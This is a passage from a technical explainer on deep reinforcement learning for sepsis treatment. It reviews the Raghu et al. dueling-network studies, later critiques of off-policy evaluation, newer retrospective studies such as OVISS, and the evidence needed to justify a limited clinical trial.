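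Fitted Q evaluation can compare saved versions of the network, but picking the version with the highest estimate reintroduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. Choosing among ten equally good versions biases the estimate as much as choosing among ten equally good actions.

Choosing a version of the policy with one part of the log and estimating its value with another part, not used for training or selection, removes the bias from random noise. Double Q-learning is based on the same idea. The split doesn't remove errors that both parts share, such as a wrong value for an action missing from the whole log.

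A more cautious approach is to fix the settings and the number of updates in advance, based on similar problems that have a simulator. This can work, since R-BVE's penalty strength transferred well between Atari games. Whatever the method, the developers should check several stopping points, because an estimated benefit that appears at only one of them is probably noise.

### The sepsis network

The best-known medical test of these networks is on sepsis treatment. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't agree on the right doses. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a dueling network with the Double DQN target on the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients, 2,315 of whom died in hospital.

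The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database, and covered up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and 48 hours after it. The researchers divided them into four-hour steps, each with 47 measurements. For each drug, they defined five dose levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors gave. This made 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The reward was +15 for survival, −15 for death and 0 at every other step.

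The researchers clipped the target network's outputs to between −15 and 15, and added a penalty for outputs outside that range. The limit of 15 is the largest possible return with these rewards. The penalty as printed depends on $|Q - 15|$, which would pull every value towards 15. They presumably meant $|Q| - 15$, but anyone reproducing the work would need to check this.

They estimated each policy's value with the doubly robust method and converted it to a death rate. For the conversion, they estimated the value of the doctors' policy with SARSA and recorded the share of patients who died at each level of that value.

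| Policy | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.87 | 13.9% ± 0.5 |
| Dueling network with Double DQN target | 10.16 | 12.8% ± 0.5 |
| Same network with compressed patient data | 10.73 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |

The doctors' figure is close to the actual death rate of 13.7% in the test data. This supports the SARSA estimate but provides little evidence about the learned policies, because nobody had followed them.

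The paper gives the potential reduction in mortality as 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. This range matches the extremes of the error bars for the network with compressed data, from 13.4 − 11.6 to 14.4 − 10.8. For the ordinary dueling network, the estimated reduction is only 1.1 points.

In a second 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu and colleagues added smaller rewards for improvements in organ function and blood lactate, and widened the limits on the values to ±20. They were more cautious about the benefit, warning that the doubly robust estimate might be unreliable. The learned policy often differed from the doctors' choices, so the estimate often relied on the model alone.

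They relied more on a graph of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed. This was not true of the sickest patients. They had little data on these patients and advised against relying on the policy for this group.

### Objections and replies

Gottesman and colleagues tested the evaluation methods on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same database. Two members of the group, Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Celi, had worked on both of Raghu's papers. The group learned a policy from clusters of patient states instead of training a dueling network, so the results concern the evaluation methods more than Raghu's policy.

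The test data had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended, and these patients' records lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

Rewards in this study were +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount of 0.95. The doctors' policy was worth about 30. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The estimate from a model of the environment was about 70 for the learned policy. But if every patient survived and stayed as long as before, the average value would be about 50, so the model's estimate could be right only if no patients died and stays were much shorter.

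The learned policy came out ahead under a weighted doubly robust estimate, though with wide uncertainty. With weighted importance sampling alone, that advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. The weights could correct for this difference only if the log contained enough severely ill patients who went untreated.

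The dose graph had a similar flaw. Gottesman and colleagues drew it for a policy of random treatments and a policy of no treatment, and both produced the same U-shaped curve as the learned policy. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels were close to zero on the graph's scale. The low mortality near a difference of zero therefore mostly reflected healthier patients receiving low doses.

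The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the log, those patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died, and there were no comparable untreated patients. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern, since an untested action can easily look better than one with many recorded deaths.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 comment by several of the same researchers, turned these objections into questions for assessing such work. They include whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors and how much of the data bears on its policy.

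Despite these problems, Gottesman and colleagues argued that ignoring the records would waste a lot of evidence. They recommended looking for small changes to current practice, using only treatments that doctors had often given. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later used each patient's full history and added safeguards against inappropriate actions. These changes address the missing information and the unlogged actions, but they do not make long matches more common.

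### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Different evaluation methods still give conflicting results for the same networks. *Smart Imitator* (2025) uses sepsis records to compare its method with several others, including a dueling Double DQN and neural fitted Q, an older method that also learns Q-values from a fixed log.

| Policy | Importance sampling value (higher is better) | Effective sample size | Estimated mortality |
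|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.4% |
| Neural fitted Q | 12.80 | 80 | 16.0% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.8% |

The dueling network looks much worse than the clinicians when evaluated by importance sampling, but much better than both of the others when evaluated by estimated mortality. At least one of these estimates must be misleading, and readers would not see the conflict if a paper reported only one of them.

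The way researchers prepare the log can also hide problems. Sepsis studies commonly use four-hour time steps, although doctors make decisions at irregular times. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulation study, found that policies trained on fixed intervals adapted poorly when the timing of decisions varied. Standard evaluation could not detect this weakness if the test data had the same fixed intervals.

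The strongest retrospective study is probably OVISS, which considered a narrower decision, whether to start the drug vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas 31% actually received it. The estimated value, calculated with weighted importance sampling, was higher for the rule than for the clinicians' choices.

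Patients whose treatment matched the rule also had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. At the average mortality in those hospitals, that would be a fall from about 41% to 36%. The researchers also looked for spurious effects on outcomes the treatment should not influence, such as whether deaths occurred in odd- or even-numbered time blocks.

These checks are much better than a dose graph, but they cannot rule out the influence of unrecorded factors. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, uses OVISS to explain the E-value, which measures how strong that influence would have to be to explain the whole association. An E-value of 1.46 means that an unrecorded factor could do so if it were linked to both vasopressin and mortality by a risk ratio of 1.46. That is not an especially strong link in intensive care, where doctors respond to many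 signs that the database doesn't record.

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomized trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which depends on each patient's condition, so the rule could still be useful. But the rule differed from ordinary care mainly in using vasopressin earlier and more often, so the trial makes a benefit as large as the one in the records less likely.

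VentPilot is a system that recommends ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a study of 4,296 adults in which patients whose care was closer to the recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in one hospital group and 3.1 more in another. Fitted Q evaluation also favored VentPilot over the clinicians. These are separate analyses, but both use records of patients whose clinicians were not following VentPilot, so an unrecorded difference between patients could affect both results.

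### What would justify a limited trial

A trial does not require proof of benefit, since providing that proof is its purpose. It does require good reason to think that the policy is unlikely to do harm. A reasonable case would include the following evidence:

- The log contains the recommended action many times in similar states, including among the sickest patients, and the policy falls back on ordinary care elsewhere.
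- Networks trained from different seeds, and with different time steps, recommend similar actions wherever the choice matters.
- Importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation both favor the policy on data from another hospital or a later period, with a large enough effective sample size for the first to mean something.
- The same methods give poor results for policies that are obviously bad, such as random treatment or none.
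- Clinicians have reviewed cases where the policy disagrees with the doctors, and can find plausible reasons for its choices.

The next step is to run the system alongside ordinary care without letting it control treatment. This shows whether it works with live data and how often doctors would reject its advice. Researchers have done this with the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that, based on past records, the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. In the study listed in Veeva Systems' *AI Clinician XP2*, intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. The study has 64 participants, counting both doctors and septic patients.

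A first randomized trial could then limit the policy to small dose changes, let doctors overrule it, and set rules in advance for stopping early. It would probably be too small to show a difference in deaths. A trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 13.9% to 12.8%, the estimate for Raghu and colleagues' ordinary dueling network. It would still need about 2,400 in each group to detect the fall to 11.2%. A limited trial can show whether doctors follow the advice, whether it causes obvious harm, and whether short-term measures such as blood pressure respond as the network predicted.
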